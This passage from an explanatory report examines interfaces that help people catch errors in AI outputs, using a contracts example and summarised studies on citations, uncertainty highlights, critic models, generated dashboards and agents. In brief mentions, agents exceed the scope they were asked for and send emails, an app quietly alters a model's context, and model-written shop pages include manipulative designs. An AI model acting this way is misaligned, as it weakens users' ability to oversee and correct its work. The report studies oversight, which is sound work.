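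Participants also said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, 79 to 97 per cent trusted each flawed plan, and 81 to 97 per cent trusted each good one. They could barely tell flawed plans from good ones, and letting people edit the plans didn't improve their judgement overall.

The scoring made some of this trust look less reasonable than it was. The researchers counted everyone who trusted the flawed plan for a credit card payment as wrong, although the plan led to the right result 78 per cent of the time without any user involvement. The currency plan is stronger evidence of misplaced trust, because it never worked without an edit and 80 to 89 per cent of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

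Judging a whole plan before seeing any results is hard, and *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that lets researchers revise the plan as results arrive. The agent proposes a plan inside a document editor, and the researcher can rewrite the steps and assign each one to the agent or to themselves. The steps run one at a time, and the researcher can change a result, or the rest of the plan, before the next step begins. If the agent's literature search misses an important paper, the researcher can add it to the list that the agent will summarise. In the contracts example, the manager might confirm the currencies and leave the extraction and the arithmetic to the agent.

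In a lab study with 16 researchers, Feng and colleagues' system, Cocoa, let people steer the agent more than a strong chat system did and was about as easy to use. Seven researchers then used it in their own work for a week and valued being able to divide the steps between themselves and the agent. These results are about steering, so they leave open whether Cocoa would help people recognise a flawed plan.

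### Convincing plans and wrong results

A visible plan may make people trust a wrong result more than they would trust the answer alone, because a numbered list of sensible steps looks like careful work. Critics of visible plans can point to the currency task, and He and colleagues also suspect that plausible plans misled their participants. But their experiment can't show that the plans increased trust, because every participant saw one. The analyst who accepted the wrong number of November returns is a more direct example, but it is a single case.

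Users are more likely to spot a mistake in a plan if the plan is specific. A manager with European suppliers would probably accept "clean the amounts and calculate the total" but object to "remove the euro signs and treat all amounts as dollars", even though both describe the same work. Making the text editable may also help a little. One participant in the experiment with 18 people said that they tended to go along with fixed assumptions but were more critical of those they could change. Another felt less need to check the result after inspecting every step, which is risky if the inspection wasn't thorough.

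An interface could also show the evidence for an assumption next to it. A line such as "currencies found: dollars in 19 contracts, euros in one" would let the manager check the assumption that all the amounts are in dollars. This line would be most reliable if ordinary software searched the contracts for currency symbols, since a model that overlooked the euros once could overlook them again.

### Steps that may not affect the answer

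The displayed step may also have little effect on the answer, which is a harder problem. Kazemitabaar and colleagues found that the model sometimes appeared to ignore an assumption that the user had edited. They note that a model can easily miss a small change in a long prompt with many instructions. The manager could replace "dollars" with "the currency in each contract", see the new wording on the screen and still get the old total.

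Whether an edit takes effect depends on what the software does with it. If the model wrote the steps as an explanation after producing the answer, editing them doesn't change the answer. An edited assumption or plan usually goes into the next prompt, where it influences the model's output but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. The agent that planned the trip to Japan had a correct plan and still picked the wrong itinerary. In a chain, an edit has a more direct effect because the edited output is the input to the next step, although the model can still add or drop something. Only code or an ordinary spreadsheet formula runs exactly as written.

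The best reply to this objection is therefore to put the important choices into a form that the computer executes. For the contracts, the table could have columns for the amount, currency and exchange rate, with a formula that multiplies the amount by the rate. The manager can test it by changing the euro rate from 1.10 to 2.00. If the Novak Tools contract is listed in euros, the total should rise by $45,000. If the total doesn't change, either it isn't calculated from the rate or the model has recorded the contract in dollars, and the manager needs to check the formula and then the contract.

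## Citations, uncertainty marks and comparisons between answers

A formula makes a table's arithmetic reliable, but the amounts still come from the contracts, and checking them means opening 20 files. Citations, uncertainty marks and comparisons between answers can make this checking easier. A citation links a claim to a passage that should support it. An uncertainty mark, such as a red highlight or the words "I'm not sure", shows which outputs are more likely to be wrong. A comparison puts several answers to the same prompt side by side, or has a second model criticise the first one's answer. Designers can add any of these to a chat, a document, a spreadsheet or a canvas.

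### From a claim to a passage

Software can produce citations by splitting documents into numbered passages and putting the relevant ones into the model's context. The model writes a passage number after each claim, and the software turns the number into a link. If a model writes a reference from memory instead, the source may not exist.

Numbering the passages a model can cite prevents it from citing sources that don't exist, because the software can reject a number that isn't on its list. But a real source may not support the claim. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, point out that AI search tools often show their links as small footnotes and that an answer can differ from the pages it cites.

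Suppose every cell of the contracts table has a link. The one next to Linden Cleaning's invented clause, "Up to 3% a year", opens section 9 of the contract, which reads "The charges in Schedule 2 apply throughout the term." Section 9 deals with prices but doesn't allow an increase. With the link, the purchasing manager can see within 20 seconds that the section doesn't support the cell. They still have to search the rest of the contract before changing the cell to "None", because the model may have cited the wrong section for a clause that does exist.

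At 20 seconds a value, checking the whole table would take 33 minutes instead of three hours and 20 minutes. The links help less with some errors than with others:

- Novak Tools' link opens a clause with the amount "€50,000". The manager will see the euro sign if they look at more than the digits.
- Calder Freight's link might open the sentence "The parties will review the rates by 31 March 2027." The date matches the table, and only someone who reads the whole sentence will notice that it isn't the end date.
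- The briefing's total has no passage to link to, because the model calculated it.
- A cell that contains "None" has no supporting passage either. If the model overlooked a price-increase clause, a citation can't reveal it.

If the model has to quote the passage, ordinary software can search the contract for the exact words. This catches invented quotations, but the sentence from section 9 would pass.

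### How often people open the sources

In an online experiment in August 2024, 308 adults in the United States answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta was right half the time, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Some answers came with three links, some with a paragraph of explanation, some with both and some with neither. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, which would usually have shown when Theta was wrong.

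| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links and explanation | 80% | 77% |

Links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Explanations made them more likely to accept both. The acceptance rates themselves shouldn't be applied to other tasks, because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong without help. This is probably why people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when they saw no links or explanation.

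Participants opened at least one link for 26 per cent of the answers that had links, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time and accepted Theta's answer the other 63 per cent. Those who didn't open a link were right 24 per cent of the time. Part of this difference may be because more careful people opened more links. Links also made people more confident when Theta was wrong (5.4 out of seven on average, against 4.9 with no links or explanation).

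People's own accounts of their checking are unreliable. For *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) recorded how people used a simulated AI search engine. Depending on the version, participants clicked on a link for 31 to 35 per cent of the answers but claimed to have read the linked sources for 64 to 72 per cent. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant assumed that an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it. In the contracts table, such a reader might feel reassured by a link labelled "Section 9: Charges" without clicking on it.

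### Highlighting improbable tokens

The software can highlight tokens that the model gave a low probability when generating them. This doesn't require running the model again, but the provider has to make the probabilities available. Spatharioti and colleagues had to use GPT-3 to test highlighting because the probabilities weren't available for GPT-3.5.

Participants in one study compared pairs of cars and chose the one with more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, 90 people used either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. For the last pair, the AI tool tended to report one car's cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down. Only 47 per cent of the people using the AI tool chose the right car, compared with 93 per cent of those using the search engine.

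In the second experiment, all 120 participants used an AI tool. One group saw measurements marked in red if their token probability was 50 per cent or less. A second group also saw the more probable measurements marked in green, and a third saw no marks. For a figure such as 47.2, the tool used only the probability of "47". On the task where the model tended to err, 26 per cent of the people without marks chose the right car, compared with 53 per cent of those who saw only red marks and 58 per cent of those who saw both colours. On the two routine tasks, where the model was mostly right, accuracy was high and about the same in all three groups.

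The marks worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people whose first query asked for the whole comparison, Spatharioti and colleagues found that 15 of the 31 who saw marks on the difficult task asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with two of the 19 who saw no marks. On the earlier routine task, five of 24 people who saw marks asked one, which suggests that the marks added little work when the answer was right.

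However, the researchers had made the marks unusually informative by giving the model the true measurements for everything except the first query of the difficult task. The red marks therefore mostly appeared on errors, and a second query would usually return the right figure. The manager can't count on either when extracting values from contracts.

A token's probability also reflects how many good ways there are to continue the text. If a contract has a notice period of three months, the model might write "90 days" or "three months". The two versions split the probability, so a correct answer can get a red mark. Conversely, price increases of up to 3 per cent are common in contracts like Linden Cleaning's, so the invented clause may get a high probability and no mark.

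### Highlighting likely edits

An alternative is to highlight the tokens that a person would probably need to change. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on computer code. Thirty programmers each did three short tasks, one without highlights and one with each kind. Each task came with a faulty solution written by OpenAI's Codex in 2022.

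The first method highlighted tokens with a probability below 0.694. For the second, the researchers asked nine other programmers to correct the same solutions, with six working on each, and highlighted every token that at least four of the six changed. They chose the thresholds so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of code.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
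| Average time, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests that the finished code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that people changed or removed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Changes to the same tokens in code without highlights | – | 23% | 47% |

People worked significantly faster with the likely-edit highlights than with the improbable-token highlights, but the differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. As the last two rows show, highlighting likely edits made people clearly more likely to change the highlighted tokens, while highlighting improbable tokens made them barely more likely to do so.

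Highlighting improbable tokens often marked harmless code, such as the correct words "class" and "return", but missed a function with the wrong name. One participant "completely ignored it" because there were so many highlights. The likely-edit highlights mostly fell on real errors, but people rated their usefulness as only neutral. Some complained that they couldn't tell from the highlight whether to delete the code, add to it or replace it.

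This version of the second method took its highlights from people who had already corrected the same code. A product wouldn't have that advantage, so it would need to predict edits from records of how people had corrected other outputs. For example, if colleagues had often fixed the currency for European suppliers, the software might mark Novak Tools' amount. Such records can't help with errors that nobody has noticed, which could easily include a made-up clause.

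### Hedges in ordinary words

A chat answer can include a hedge, a phrase that expresses doubt. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of hedges on 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023 and could use any other resources. Most of them also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them right and half wrong. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in a general form ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

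| What participants saw | Correct answers when the AI was right | Correct answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 78% | 65% |
| AI answers without hedges | 89% | 33% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 90% | 48% |
| AI answers, half with general hedges | 89% | 40% |

The hedges helped people reject wrong answers without lowering their accuracy when the AI was right. But people who saw no AI answers still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong.

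Comparing individual answers with and without a hedge gives a less favourable result. In the group with general hedges, a hedge raised the share of wrong answers that people caught from 33 to 48 per cent, but lowered the share of right answers they accepted from 95 to 83 per cent. In the group with first-person hedges, the share of wrong answers caught rose from 44 to 52 per cent, and the share of right answers accepted fell from about 93 to 89 per cent. The analysis was exploratory, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

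The loss of right answers isn't surprising. The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave people no information about whether the answer was right and could only make them more cautious. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system than people who saw none (2.91 against 3.25 out of five).

Hedges are most useful when they appear mainly on wrong answers. Suppose the model hedges on ten of the 100 contract values, and two of the three wrong values are among those ten. The manager can check the ten in 20 minutes and find both errors. If the hedges were placed at random, the same check would find 0.3 errors on average. Models may not place hedges well. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) concludes that language models systematically fail to express their uncertainty, which can lead people to rely on wrong answers.

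### Lining up many answers

Contradictions within a single answer can also be a sign of error. In the Theta experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One explanation put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People accepted 70 per cent of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83 per cent of those with a consistent one. Most people accepted the wrong answer even when the conflicting statements were in the same paragraph.

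Contradictions between separate answers are harder to spot, because the reader has to remember one answer while reading the next. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, built a tool that lines up dozens of answers by finding the sentences that play the same part in each. It extends ChainForge, the node graph for testing prompts, and works as follows:

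1. The software splits the answers into sentences and puts each sentence in a group of its own.
2. It measures how many words each pair of sentences shares, allowing for their length, and how close their positions are within their answers.
3. Starting with the most similar pair, it merges the groups that contain the two sentences if they are close enough in both wording and position. At least 70 per cent of the sentences in the merged group must come from different answers.
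4. It gives each group its own colour, or lists the sentences of a group under one another and greys out any word that matches the one directly above it.

If the manager generated five briefings, the five sentences about Calder Freight would appear together. If the first four read "The Calder Freight contract ends in March" and the last read "The Calder Freight contract ends in June", nearly all the text after the first line would be grey, but "June" would not.

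Another view highlights the five most distinctive words in each answer. In a common version of the calculation, a word's score is

f × ln(N/n)

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the answer, N is the number of answers and n is the number of answers that contain the word. If "June" occurs once, in one of the five briefings, it scores ln 5, or 1.61. "March" occurs once in each of the other four and scores ln(5/4), or 0.22. However, an unusual but harmless word such as "furthermore" could score as high as "June", and the highlights don't show whether June or March is right.

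Gero and colleagues had 24 graduate students use both the tool and a plain list of answers. In one task, the students chose and edited one of nine versions of an email. In the other, they had up to ten minutes to list the differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. The researchers report that, with the tool, participants could manage tasks they had considered too difficult. But neither task involved finding factual errors, so the study did not measure how often participants detected them.

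Answers in a table are easier to compare than answers in prose because each value has a fixed place. The manager could extract the 100 values five times and have ordinary software mark every cell where the runs differ. If eight cells differed, checking them would take 16 minutes.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence

If each of the five runs independently had a 3 per cent chance of getting a value wrong, three or more would be wrong for only about one in 3,900 values. A majority vote would then be almost as good as checking the value in the contract.

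But the runs use the same model, prompt and contracts, so their errors are not independent. If the wording of Calder Freight's contract causes an error in one run, it will probably cause the same error in others, and all five may give March. If the prompt doesn't define "end date", all five may use the end of the first term. If every run made the same mistakes, five matching answers would be no more reliable than one.

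Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes, and the six models in *Generative Gap Filling* all missed the same unusual contracts. Several models could likewise report a nonexistent price-increase clause in Linden Cleaning's contract if similar contracts usually have one.

Disagreement between answers is more informative than agreement. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same birthday, a user could tell that at least two were wrong without knowing the right one. If three runs report a price-increase clause for Linden Cleaning and two report "None", the manager should open the contract rather than accept the majority answer.

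### A second model as critic

A critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's answer. The software gives the critic the contract, the question and the answer, and shows its objections next to the value. For Linden Cleaning, a useful objection would be "Section 9 fixes the charges for the whole term", because the manager can check that in the contract instead of trusting the critic.

A second model may be able to judge an answer better than the model that wrote it. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite research in which separate models trained to estimate confidence were often more accurate than the original model's own statements of confidence. Errors are still difficult to find, though. In the spreadsheet repair tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 restored only about half of the affected cells.

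Asking the same model to reconsider is less promising. Before the Theta experiment, the researchers watched 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT in June 2024. The participants then tried follow-up prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". Their final answer changed in only three of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. They became more confident in 19 cases, sometimes because they saw ChatGPT repeat an answer, and less confident in eight. A follow-up prompt can therefore make someone surer of an answer without improving it, although this was a small study of an older model.

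A critic also takes up the manager's time with false objections. Suppose it objects to two of the three wrong contract values and to five of the 97 right ones. Checking these seven objections takes the manager 14 minutes and uncovers two errors. Finding two errors so quickly would be a good result, as long as the manager remembers that the critic may have missed others.

### Errors that nobody marked

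In this example, one error remains among the 93 values without an objection, so the chance that any one of them is wrong has fallen from 3 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. If a check catches 80 per cent of errors and an error costs $500, as in the earlier example, checking one of these values is worth about $4.30 and costs $2 of the manager's time, so the manager should still check all 93. But the table now looks as if someone has already checked it, and the manager may well stop after the seven objections.

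Highlights and links create the same problem. A value without a red highlight may look safe, and a value with a link may look as if someone has checked it against the source. A green highlight marks a value as probably right, so a green highlight on a wrong value could do more harm than no highlight. Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about this risk, because most of the errors in it were marked red.

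It isn't clear how much marking some outputs makes people less careful with the unmarked ones. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the general-hedge group caught 33 per cent of the wrong answers that had no hedge, the same share as people who never saw a hedge. The first-person group caught 44 per cent. A missing hedge therefore didn't seem to make people less careful. But participants saw only eight questions, and half of the answers had hedges. Someone who works for months with a tool that rarely marks anything might behave differently.

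In the code study, highlighting likely edits does not appear to have made programmers neglect the rest of the code. With the highlights, 87 per cent of the unhighlighted tokens survived unchanged, compared with 79 per cent of all tokens in the code without highlights, but the 79 per cent includes the tokens that most needed correction. A rough calculation from the study's averages suggests that without those tokens, the figure would also be about 87 per cent.

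One coding task provides weak evidence in the other direction. Deleting the single highlighted "0" made the program pass all the tests, but it still failed in one unusual case. Three of the nine people with this highlight submitted code with that error, compared with two of the eleven without highlights. The three took 6.8 minutes on average and the two took 7.5, so the highlight may have encouraged the first group to stop early. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat this as inconclusive, and with so few people the differences could easily be due to chance.

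A table can reduce the risk by recording each kind of check separately. For every value, it could show whether the cited section exists, whether repeated runs agreed, whether a critic objected and whether a person has read the clause. Linden Cleaning's clause might pass the first three checks, but a blank under the fourth would show the manager that nobody has yet compared it with the contract.

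## Interfaces that the model generates for the task

Few products include a table that records each kind of check separately, but the purchasing manager could ask a model to build one. Instead of replying with text, the model can write a small program with charts, filters and buttons. Because the model generates this interface, it can contain errors, as any other model output can.

### From a request to a working screen

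Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, describe a system that does this with Claude 3.7. If the manager asked it for an overview of the 20 contracts, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The model infers the task and writes a list of requirements, such as "show upcoming deadlines" and "compare spending by supplier".
2. It writes a structured description of the screens, the routes between them and the behaviour of each part.
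3. It turns the description into the code of a web page, using a library of ready-made parts, such as charts and maps, and material from a web search.
4. It writes scoring criteria for this particular request and scores several versions of the page from 0 to 100. The best version and its evaluation go into the next round. The system stops when a version scores at least 90, or after five rounds.

The description in the second step treats each part of the screen as a finite state machine:

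M = (S, E, δ, s₀)

S is the set of states the part can be in, and E is the set of user actions. δ gives the next state for each state and action, and s₀ is the starting state. A list of contracts might have two states, "all contracts" and "ending this year", with a button for each. It starts with all contracts, and clicking the second button narrows it to those ending this year. The description also limits what the manager can find out, because no sequence of clicks will show the currencies if neither state includes them.

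The scoring made the pages more popular. Judges preferred the full system in 78 per cent of comparisons with a version that generated each page once, without refinement. They preferred the simpler version in 17 per cent. But the same model writes both the requirements and the criteria. If it omits currencies from the requirements, it may well omit them from the criteria too, and a page without them can score 95.

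### Free code, fixed components and ready-made screens

Letting the model write the code allows almost any screen, but *TaskArtisan* (2026) notes that the results can be unreliable. One alternative is to let the model choose among fixed components, as in A2UI, an open standard from Google. According to Google's *Introducing A2UI*, the application keeps a catalogue of approved components, such as cards, buttons and text fields, and the model can request only those. The model sends a description instead of a program, so the application never has to run code that a model wrote. Google Cloud explains that the description consists of a tree of components and, separately, the values they display.

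In a third approach, a developer writes the screen in advance and the model only calls it up. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, announced MCP Apps in January 2026. This extension lets a tool open a form or dashboard inside a chat, and the same form or dashboard works in several products, including Claude and ChatGPT. One of the project's examples is a contract analysis tool that highlights clauses in the PDF for the user to approve or flag.

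| | What the model decides | What people can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Free code | Everything on the screen | The code, if they can read it |
| Fixed components | Which components appear and what they display | The list of components and the values, if the product shows them |
| Ready-made screen | When to open it and what to send to it | The template, which the chat product can review before displaying it |

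The restrictions mainly protect against harmful code. A model limited to approved components can leave out the currencies as easily as one that writes its own code. MCP Apps run in an isolated frame, and the chat product can log their messages, but neither measure checks whether an app highlights the right clauses. An app can also "quietly update the model's context", so the visible conversation may no longer include all the information the model is using.

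### What people preferred

Chen and colleagues tested their system on 100 requests that Claude 3.7 had written, ten in each of ten fields, such as business strategy, education and data analysis. They recruited 428 judges, all regular chatbot users in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree. Three judges compared each pair of answers, and the majority decided. In a later study, 76 people compared answers to 380 requests of their own. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced both the chat replies and the interfaces.

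| Compared with the generated interface | Generated interface preferred | Tie | Other preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply from Claude 3.7 | 84% | 4% | 12% |
| Chat reply from GPT-4o | 69% | 1% | 30% |
| Web page from Claude 3.7, made by adding a request for an interface | 75% | 8% | 17% |
| Chat reply to the participant's own request | 50.8% | 8.2% | 41.1% |

The paper's abstract reports "up to a 72% improvement in human preference", which appears to be the gap of 72 percentage points between 84 and 12 per cent in the most favourable comparison. That comparison also put chat at a disadvantage, because about a quarter of Claude's replies had included an artifact and the researchers removed these to compare the generated interfaces with text alone. The generated pages could take several minutes to make. With people's own requests, the generated interfaces led by less than ten points,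 although the change of model may explain some of the drop.

Neither study tested accuracy or error detection. In the main study, a page with a wrong total could win on every measure, because the judges rated only how well the answer matched the request, its efficiency, usability, ease of learning, clarity and appearance, and their own satisfaction.

Of the judges' comments that mentioned credibility or professionalism, 86.5 per cent favoured the generated interface. Judges called it more authoritative even though many of them thought both answers were reasonable. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the layout and warn that a polished, tool-like page may make people overconfident in false content. There is a similar concern about the conversations with artifacts in Anthropic's AI Fluency Index.

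In *Generative UI*, Google researchers Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) also found a strong preference for generated pages over ordinary formatted text when generation time was not considered. Pages by human experts were still better overall, but the generated ones were at least comparable in half the cases.

### Jelly's editable data model

When a model rewrites a page's code after every request, the user can't easily tell what else has changed. Cao, Jiang and Xia (2025), in *Generative and Malleable User Interfaces with Generative and Evolving Task-Driven Data Model*, built a system called Jelly to avoid this. In Jelly, the model first writes a data model, which has three parts:

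- The schema lists the kinds of things the task involves and their attributes. A contract might have a supplier, an end date and an annual amount.
- The dependencies state how one attribute affects another. A change can trigger an update, such as a new total, or a validation, such as rejecting an end date that comes before the start date.
- The data are the values themselves.

The model then labels each attribute, for example as an editable date. Fixed rules turn the labels into parts of the screen, such as a calendar for an editable date. When the user asks for a change, Jelly changes the data model first and then redraws the screen from it. A side panel shows the schema, and the user can return to any earlier state.

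With Jelly, the manager could read the short list of attributes, notice that currency is missing and type "add the currency of each contract". That is much easier than looking for an omission in several hundred lines of code. The manager would still need to check the new column, because the prototype relied mainly on data the model had generated.

Cao and colleagues had two people rate the data models that GPT-4o wrote for 50 requests. About 94 per cent of the attributes were necessary and expected, and 91.5 per cent of the dependencies linked the right things. But the raters judged only the attributes that were there, so the first figure doesn't show how often the model left out an essential one, such as currency in a contracts schema.

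Eight people then used Jelly for two tasks of their own choice. They all found it easy to adapt, and only three of their 120 follow-up messages failed. Nearly half of the changes they asked for (57 of 118) added something to the schema, so people do add what is missing, at least when they notice it. Three participants found the schema panel useful for understanding changes, and one of them used it to confirm that a trip itinerary had a new weather field before looking at the generated screen. The others relied mainly on the screen. The study had no planted errors and no comparison group.

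### Canvases in GitHub Copilot

Generated work surfaces reached software developers in June 2026, when GitHub (2026) added canvases to its Copilot app for working with coding agents. A canvas can be a task board, a release checklist or a spreadsheet in a panel beside the chat.

The user types a command and describes the workflow, and the agent writes the canvas. GitHub's documentation describes a task board where people move cards with the mouse, the agent moves them through commands such as "move_card", and both change the same stored data. The code is in ordinary files, often separate from the data, and a team can keep a shared canvas in its code repository. A programmer can therefore read the code to see exactly what a canvas does, but a purchasing manager probably can't.

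GitHub promotes canvases partly as an aid to oversight. In GitHub's *How canvases make agentic workflows visible, steerable, and cost-efficient*, Ayan Gupta, who promotes the company's products to developers, writes that long chats make plans, decisions and approvals hard to find. His canvas for modernising old Java programs shows the current stage, what is blocking progress and what still needs a person's approval. Making it used about 3,000 AI credits, which he considers worthwhile for recurring work. He reports no measurements of errors. In September, *When chat is the wrong UI* (Holland, 2026) recommended canvases to developers who need "something more tangible than a chat box".

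The same tool can produce a canvas that encourages hasty decisions. Carroll, a writer at GitHub, asked for one that shows a software project's issues (bug reports and other requests) as cards, one at a time. The user swipes right to "ship" an issue and left to reject it. This gets through a backlog quickly, but anything the agent left off the card is unlikely to affect the decision.

### A dashboard without a currency column

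Suppose the manager asks for a contracts dashboard. The model has extracted the amount for Novak Tools correctly this time, as 50,000 with "EUR" in a separate field. The dashboard has a total, a chart of spending by supplier, a list of upcoming deadlines and a table of suppliers, end dates and amounts. The table has no currency column, and the dashboard's code adds the euros to the dollars.

The total is again $5,000 too low, but the error is now harder to find. If the manager checks each amount in the table against its contract, the digits will match. The error arises because the table leaves out the currencies, and nothing on the screen prompts the manager to think of them.

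The deadlines list hides a different error. The model still has the wrong end date for Calder Freight, so in January the dashboard treats the cancellation deadline as past and drops the contract from the list. A manager might have questioned the date if the list had shown it.

The controls also affect checking. If the dashboard has a "Reviewed" button in each row but no button that opens the contract, the manager can approve a row in a second but needs two minutes to check it. The manager didn't choose this arrangement and may not notice it.

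Dashboards designed by people also leave things out, but a published dashboard has many users, any of whom may report a missing column. A generated one may have a single user who has never seen another version. Bernstein (2026), in *The Interface of Theseus*, expects people to use and discard such screens routinely, and he concedes that they can't become familiar the way fixed ones do. Someone who uses the same contracts table every month would probably notice if the currencies vanished. Microsoft gave up its self-adjusting menus after users complained that they were unpredictable. Bernstein replies that people put up with confusing software if it is useful enough, as they did with the file-sharing program Napster. That may explain why people would use generated screens, but it doesn't help them notice an omission.

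Two studies suggest that these worries are realistic, though neither tested omissions. *Deception at Scale* (2025) examined parts of online shops that language models had written. More than half contained at least one design that manipulates or misleads users, although the basic prompts hadn't asked for any. Stressing business interests in the prompt increased the number of these designs by more than stressing users' interests ever reduced it. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), beginners made charts with ChatGPT. Eight of them trusted the charts because they looked clear, even when the charts had design flaws they hadn't recognised. The researchers found only three attempts to verify the data.

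### Cheaper checks and the evidence needed

A model can also generate a screen for checking. The manager could ask for one that shows each value beside the matching clause, with the currency and a button for the next value. The correction screen for charts by He and colleagues showed how quick checking can be with such a layout. No company would build a special screen for one manager's 20 contracts, but a model can make one in minutes.

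It matters whether a generated screen only gathers evidence or also gives a verdict. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared aids for checking AI answers against a PDF. When people also saw a language model's explanation recommending a decision, they accepted more answers and missed more errors than with the PDF alone. A screen that shows the clause next to the amount therefore seems safer than one that adds "Amount confirmed".

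Software could also reveal some omissions. When the data are kept separate from the interface, as in Jelly and A2UI, an ordinary program can compare the two and print "Not shown: currency" under the table. It wouldn't catch the omission if the model had never extracted the currencies.

Researchers could test whether generated screens help or harm oversight by giving people the same contracts, with the same planted errors, in either a fixed table with every field or a generated dashboard. They would need to generate many dashboards separately, because a single one might include or omit the crucial column by chance. Some errors should be visible on the dashboards, and others only in fields that the model tends to leave out. The researchers would then compare detection rates, wrongful rejections and time taken.

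The result would depend heavily on how often the model hides the evidence. Suppose people catch 50 per cent of all errors with the fixed table. With the dashboard, they catch 80 per cent of the errors it makes visible and none of the others. If h is the share of errors that the dashboard hides, it does better overall when

0.8 × (1 − h) > 0.5

or when h is below 37.5 per cent. If hidden errors cost more than visible ones, the limit is lower.

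## Agents that return finished work

A faulty dashboard does no damage until the purchasing manager acts on it, but an agent can act before the manager does. It works through a task in many steps, using tools such as files, a browser and email, then returns the result. Suppose the manager gives an agent the folder of 20 contracts and asks for the table, the briefing and a calendar of cancellation deadlines. The manager also asks it to email every supplier whose contract allows price increases and request that the supplier hold its prices. An hour later, the manager has a workbook, a briefing, 20 calendar entries and copies of nine emails the agent has sent.

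One of the emails went to Linden Cleaning, whose contract has no price-increase clause. The manager can delete the invented clause from the table, but Linden can still see from the email that its customer thinks the contract allows price increases.

The manager also had fewer chances to notice the error. In a chat, they would have seen the table before asking for the briefing, and the briefing before writing to anyone. The agent did all three steps without stopping, so the manager had to check the values, the text and the actions in a single review at the end.

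Most agent runs are much shorter than an hour. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median stretch of work by Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, lasted about 45 seconds before the agent stopped or the user interrupted it. But the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. By August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company Nuro had agents working overnight and returning finished code for review in the morning.

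### What an agent's screen shows

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research with most of the controls designers have proposed for agents. The left half of the screen shows the agent's messages, and the right half shows the browser it is using.

| | What the user sees | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Steps in plain language | Edit, regenerate or accept it before work starts |
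| Progress | A progress bar and a live view of the browser | Pause the agent, send it a message or take over the browser |
| Action log | The actions taken in each step, with screenshots | Open a finished step and read what happened |
| Permission request | One proposed action, such as uploading a file | Approve or refuse it |
| Result | A text answer and any files | Check it against the log or ask follow-up questions |

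The user can run several tasks at once, and a red dot marks any task that needs attention. Claude Code also presents plans, asks for permission and lets users interrupt. Anthropic expects its Cowork and similar products to make agents accessible to more people.

An action log is a complete record of what an agent did, but a poor tool for finding errors. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of agents' written summaries, cites three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which people found it cumbersome to check an agent's work with basic logs. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. In the contracts example, the log would show that the agent opened Linden Cleaning's contract, filled in a cell and sent an email, but the manager would still have to read the contract to learn that the clause doesn't exist.

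### Before the agent starts

At this point, the manager has the request, the plan and the permission settings, but no results. Nothing needs undoing yet, so changing course takes only as long as editing a line. The manager can also limit what the agent may do, for example by letting it draft emails but not send them. That limit would have kept the message to Linden Cleaning in the drafts folder, even if the manager never suspected that the clause was wrong.

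In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported that agents did more than they were asked, even while staying within their permissions. For example, an agent with permission to send email could write to all 20 suppliers when it was asked to write to only nine.

People seem to look harder at plans than at individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. But a plan gives people more to disagree with, and a rejection may mean only that they prefer another approach. People can also approve a plausible plan that never works, as described earlier in the discussion of editable plans.

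Mozannar and colleagues tested how much a knowledgeable user could help Magentic-UI answer 162 questions from GAIA, a set of tasks that require browsing, files and code. Running on GPT-4o without a user, it answered 30.3 per cent correctly. With a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each task, it answered 51.9 per cent correctly, although it asked this user for help in only 10 per cent of the tasks.

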